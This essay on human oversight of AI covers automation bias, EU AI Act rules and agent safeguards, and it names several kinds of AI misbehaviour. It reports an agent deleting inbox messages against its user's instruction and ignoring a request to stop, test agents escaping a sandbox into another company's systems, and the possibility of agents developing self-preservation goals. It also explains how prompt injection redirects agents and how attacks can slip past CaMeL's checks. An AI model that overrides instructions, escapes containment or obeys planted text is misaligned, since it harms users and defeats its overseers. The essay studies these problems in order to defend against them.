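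A defender of the AI Act can reply that Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the hiring tool's bias by design first, regardless of who oversees the tool later. Under the draft guidelines, a recruiter's signature does not remove that duty. This answers Green in principle, but in practice a provider that judges its own remaining risk has a reason to assume that recruiters will catch much of the remaining bias, and the experiments show how wrong that assumption can be.

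Unaided people are also biased and make mistakes. An employer that stops using its ranking tool goes back to recruiters with their own preferences, and in medicine, correct AI advice clearly helped. This is a good argument for using some AI tools, but not for relying on human overseers as a safeguard, because a tool that is better than people on average may still make errors that people fail to catch.

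### Designs that improved oversight

The best answer to Green would be oversight that measurably works, and there is some evidence of it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each case. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the results of three language models from different families.

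The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Pakistani trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores on a similar measure by 14 points. The cues may therefore recover about half the loss, though the two trials used different models and physicians, and the true effect could be small.

The traffic light works like a second barrier, and it fails if it shares a weakness with the first. Three models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to detect one they would have made themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could make a physician even less careful. A trial with errors that ChatGPT made on its own would be a better test.

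Simpler changes to the task can also help, as the short note did in the apartment experiments. The Act contains one such measure for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately, although national or EU law can waive this for policing and border control. If each person misses one false match in five, and they err independently, both will miss only one in 25. The real share would be higher, because two people who have seen the same high-confidence match will probably make some of the same mistakes.

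Finding out whether Green's objection applies to a given system therefore requires measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can establish that the hiring tool has an override button, but not that recruiters press it at the right times.

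An experiment on the hiring tool can be small. The provider could plant 100 invented applications whose merits experts have agreed on, and make the tool rank 50 of them wrongly. If recruiters correct 30 of the 50, their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 points either way. The other 50 show how often recruiters overrule the tool when it is right. They should not know which applications are invented, and the employer should repeat the test after some months, when the tool has become routine.

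## AI agents: limits on what they can do and approval by users

An AI agent can act on its own output, whereas a hiring tool gives its ranking to a recruiter, who decides what to do with it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Most current agents are built around a language model, a machine-learning model that learned to write by training on huge amounts of text. When the model writes a request in the right format, such as a request to open a mailbox, run a program or pay a bill, ordinary software carries it out.

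An AI agent's main hazards come from its permissions. A language model that can only write text may give bad financial advice, but one with access to a bank account can also empty the account.

### How a document can redirect an agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its programming agent, lists four reasons why an agent may do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user would have approved, misjudge how far the effects of an action will spread, follow instructions that somebody planted in a document (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own.

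Prompt injection works because a language model receives one stream of text, in which the user's request is followed by the contents of any emails, files or web pages the agent opens. Nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from material the agent is only meant to read. If an email contains an instruction to forward all other emails to a stranger, the model may treat it as part of its task. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the problem, knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while only processing another (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

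Companies can train models to resist planted instructions, or add filters to detect them. Both make successful attacks rarer, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Willison therefore considers 99% a failing grade in security, although it would be a good result against accidental errors.

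### Withholding permissions

Designers can instead assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit what happens then. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, cites a rule from a paper on agent design that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The "trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An outsider needs all three to steal data through an agent, so a designer can prevent the theft by removing one. For example, an agent that summarises email does not need to send any, and one that compares hotels on the web does not need to read the user's mailbox.

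The strength of a limit on an agent depends on how the designer withholds the permission. An agent that never receives the bank password cannot make a payment, whatever the model writes. This is inherently safe design for that hazard, like a motor too weak to hurt anyone. If the agent has the password and a separate program blocks payments, the block is only added protection. A written instruction not to pay is weaker still. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to.

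Some agents need to spend money, but a designer can still reduce the hazard. An agent that books travel could have a prepaid card with $200 on it instead of access to the user's account, so that it can lose at most $200.

Designers can also have agents prefer actions that people can undo. An agent can write a draft instead of sending an email, move a file to a recycling folder instead of erasing it, or hold a payment for an hour. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses this principle in its automatic mode. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without further checks because programmers can review the changes in their version-control system, which keeps earlier copies.

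Most of what agents do already seems to be reversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that businesses and programmers had built on its models. Only 0.8% were classed as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

Another common limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching other computers. This isolation can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated conditions broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

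How much an agent may do without asking is separate from how capable it is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore treats autonomy as something developers can choose. Restrictions make an agent less useful for some tasks. For example, an agent barred from sending email cannot email a file for a user.

### How CaMeL sends a file

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that lets an agent keep risky permissions but prevents untrusted text from controlling how the agent uses them. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request in five steps.

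1. **Plan.** A first language model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. **Open the notes.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the notes but never shows them to the planner.
3. **Extract the details.** A second language model reads the notes and returns a document name and an address. This "quarantined" model has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself.
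4. **Label the results.** The interpreter records that both values came from the notes. The label stays on anything the program derives from them.
5. **Check before sending.** A security policy, also ordinary software, looks at the recipient, the document and their labels. If the user has already marked the address as trusted, the email goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user or refuse.

An attacker might plant text in the notes to have private files sent to a stranger. The planner wrote the program before the notes were opened, so the text cannot add a second email or a search for other files. It may still fool the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's two-model design from 2023 would then send the document to that address. In CaMeL, the policy check in step 5 stops the email because the address is unknown.

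Steps 1 to 3 come close to inherently safe design because they remove the route through which text in the notes could change the plan. The policy check is an added protection, since the permission to send email remains and the check has to work every time.

### Benchmark results and their cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. They report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protected system therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, also cites the 77% figure.

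Some of that loss in completed tasks may disappear as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in systems where one agent gives work to others. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% succeeded, and with an extended version that also protects the messages between agents, none did. Systems using the extended version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

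### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the plan, but the text can still be false. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, defines the guarantee precisely as a rule that changing untrusted data cannot change any value labelled "trusted". Bob's address comes from the notes, so it is labelled "untrusted" and the guarantee does not cover it. If the planted text replaces Bob's address with another trusted colleague's, a policy that checks only whether the recipient is trusted will let the email through. Planted text can also make a summary of the notes false without causing anything to be sent.

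The guarantee also weakens when agents delegate work. One agent may correctly treat some text as untrusted but then include it in a request to a second agent. The second agent takes the whole request, including the untrusted text, as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system could fail in this way even when every agent in it ran CaMeL. Their extension keeps instructions and data in separate channels.

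CaMeL's policies cover one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes another extension, points out that CaMeL has no general language for rules about a whole run. A policy can check whether each email may be sent, but a rule that the agent must eventually answer every customer is harder to state.

CaMeL also doesn't prevent a bad plan. If the user asks the agent to "clean up" a folder and the planner writes a program that deletes everything in it, the guarantee still holds because no outsider has interfered.

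Finally, somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. When the policies don't determine whether an action is allowed, the system asks the user. For example, an unfamiliar address may belong to a new client or to a thief, and a user who clicks "yes" by habit will let the agent send the document in either case.

### AI without goals of its own

CaMeL restricts what an agent can do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues go further and propose building systems that understand the world but have no goals of their own. They fear that very capable agents could develop goals that conflict with human interests, such as self-preservation. Permissions may not contain an agent that is better at finding gaps than its designers are at closing them.

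One part of their "Scientist AI" would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would have no task to complete in the world and so no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

Such a system could also check the actions of ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

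*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(harm if the theory is true)

In a hypothetical example, an email asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account. The system assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the supplier has changed banks, in which case paying does no harm, and 10% to fraud, in which case paying has a 90% chance of causing harm. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so a limit of 1% would block the payment, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would approve it.

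One objection is that people can easily turn such a system into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action and repeat. The goal would then be in the program and the user's request instead of the model, but the actions would be much the same. People also have strong reasons to do this. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will tend to outperform systems that only give advice, partly because agents can act without waiting for a person and can choose what to learn from. The proposal does not remove these incentives, but keeping the goal outside the model still helps, because people can read and change a short program much more easily than a goal somewhere in a model's millions of numbers.

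Another objection is that the system might develop goals anyway. A prediction can affect what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse starts a run on the bank. If training rewarded a system for forecasts that came true, the system could learn to make forecasts that cause themselves to come true. Bengio and colleagues want to keep the effects of an answer out of the training objective, but their paper is a research plan and does not test a finished system. Using Scientist AI as a check also requires somebody to define harm and choose the limit. In the invoice example, a limit of 1% would also delay many honest suppliers.

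*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) makes the more modest proposal of accepting agents but adjusting how strongly they act on their own. It treats agency as measurable separately from intelligence, and suggests "sliders" that adjust it by directly changing a model's internal state. People can set a slider to suit the agent's task, as they would a robot's speed, but they can also turn it back up.

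### How often users approve and interrupt

Most agents that can do serious damage still rely on their users as a safeguard. Before a risky action, the agent shows a prompt and waits for permission, but the published data suggest that users seldom refuse.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

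If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. They may pay more attention to plans because plans are easier to judge than technical commands and appear less often. They may also reject a plan simply because it is a poor solution, so the comparison does not show whether they approve prompts carelessly.

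Anthropic's usage study found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session people did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

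That may be partly right, but most interruptions do not seem to be about safety. The most common reasons were to supply technical information or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. A user who is in a hurry or has come to trust the agent may therefore pay little attention to an approval prompt.

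### Whether users notice harmful actions

Experiments are better evidence than approval rates because the researchers know which requests are dangerous. In the largest one, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, which is much what one would expect from Bainbridge's work on watching reliable machines.

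The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone do not easily explain the drop within a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

People are also poor at noticing when an agent misleads them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, put 303 participants through realistic scenarios, some from healthcare and software development, in which an attacker had taken over the agent. Only 8.6% perceived the deception. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more easily deceived than other people.

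Better prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

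The 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
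| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information, although they took about twice as long to decide. It is less certain that rearranging the facts helped. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last prompt than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly one in four unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Real users meet far fewer unsafe requests, so they may well do worse.

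### Letting users write the rules

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask users for general rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions while handling a day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

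One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a language model reviewed each action first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant, and 53.9% were blocked. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

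The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. It is not clear why they were more permissive than the others, but they may have felt that the rules they had written already protected them.

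Some of these approvals did no harm. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. Yan also added late recruits only to the third group, so the comparison was not fully random. But participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, and as in the Delft driving simulator, this feeling poorly predicted what they actually prevented.

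### Automated checks in place of prompts

Since 14 August 2026, an automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks any action that seems dangerous or unauthorised. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken one cannot influence it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

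In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A tired user therefore adds little as a second barrier. Testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, catching 5% of them compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

The check does less well with errors that agents make on their own. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, Anthropic found that it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

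Hossain and colleagues tried a similar approach without using a second language model in place of the user. Their software records where each file came from and blocks any action that would break the user's instruction or whose history is incomplete. With one agent, it cut harmful results from 43.3% to 5.0%. Showing people the same kind of record led to a smaller improvement in the experiment with users, though the two tests measured different things.

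### Tracking and tracing for agents

If users cannot usefully approve every action, the remaining human control has to come from decisions made before and after the agent works. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) revise the two conditions of meaningful human control accordingly.

They apply tracking, the condition that a system responds to the relevant human reasons, mainly to distant reasons such as a person's plans, values and duties. In their example, an agent answers a research leader's mail and arranges her meetings. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students. The leader considers supervising them one of her main duties, and would object to this pattern even though she would have approved each refusal.

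Suppose 10 students and 30 other people ask for a meeting, and the agent declines 8 of the students (80%) and 4 of the others (13%). An approval prompt for a single meeting would not show this difference.

Baum and colleagues want the user to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it, the user sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. The research leader could write that students come before journalists and that the agent must alert her if it declines more than three students in a week. Designers then have to make the agent follow the agenda through training, limits inside the system and limits outside it, such as withheld permissions. The user later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

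Tracing, the condition that someone who understands the system can be held responsible for it, also changes. Baum and colleagues ask whoever delegates work to an agent to answer for its actions even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, the research leader owes those affected an explanation, even if she could not have foreseen the mistake. This closes a responsibility gap in one sense, since someone always has to answer, but it is fairest when that person had a real chance to prevent the harm. A user who could choose only between "allow" and "deny" had little chance to do so, far less than the company that designed the agent, and could end up taking the blame for a system they barely controlled, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

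Yan's experiment suggests that many people will not write a useful agenda unaided. Most participants postponed the decision even though they had only four rules to set. A research leader who uses an agent every day has more reason to make the effort, and the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with decisions about a whole task. Designers can make writing an agenda easier by setting strict defaults, so that an agent cannot send money or delete files until its user deliberately allows it.
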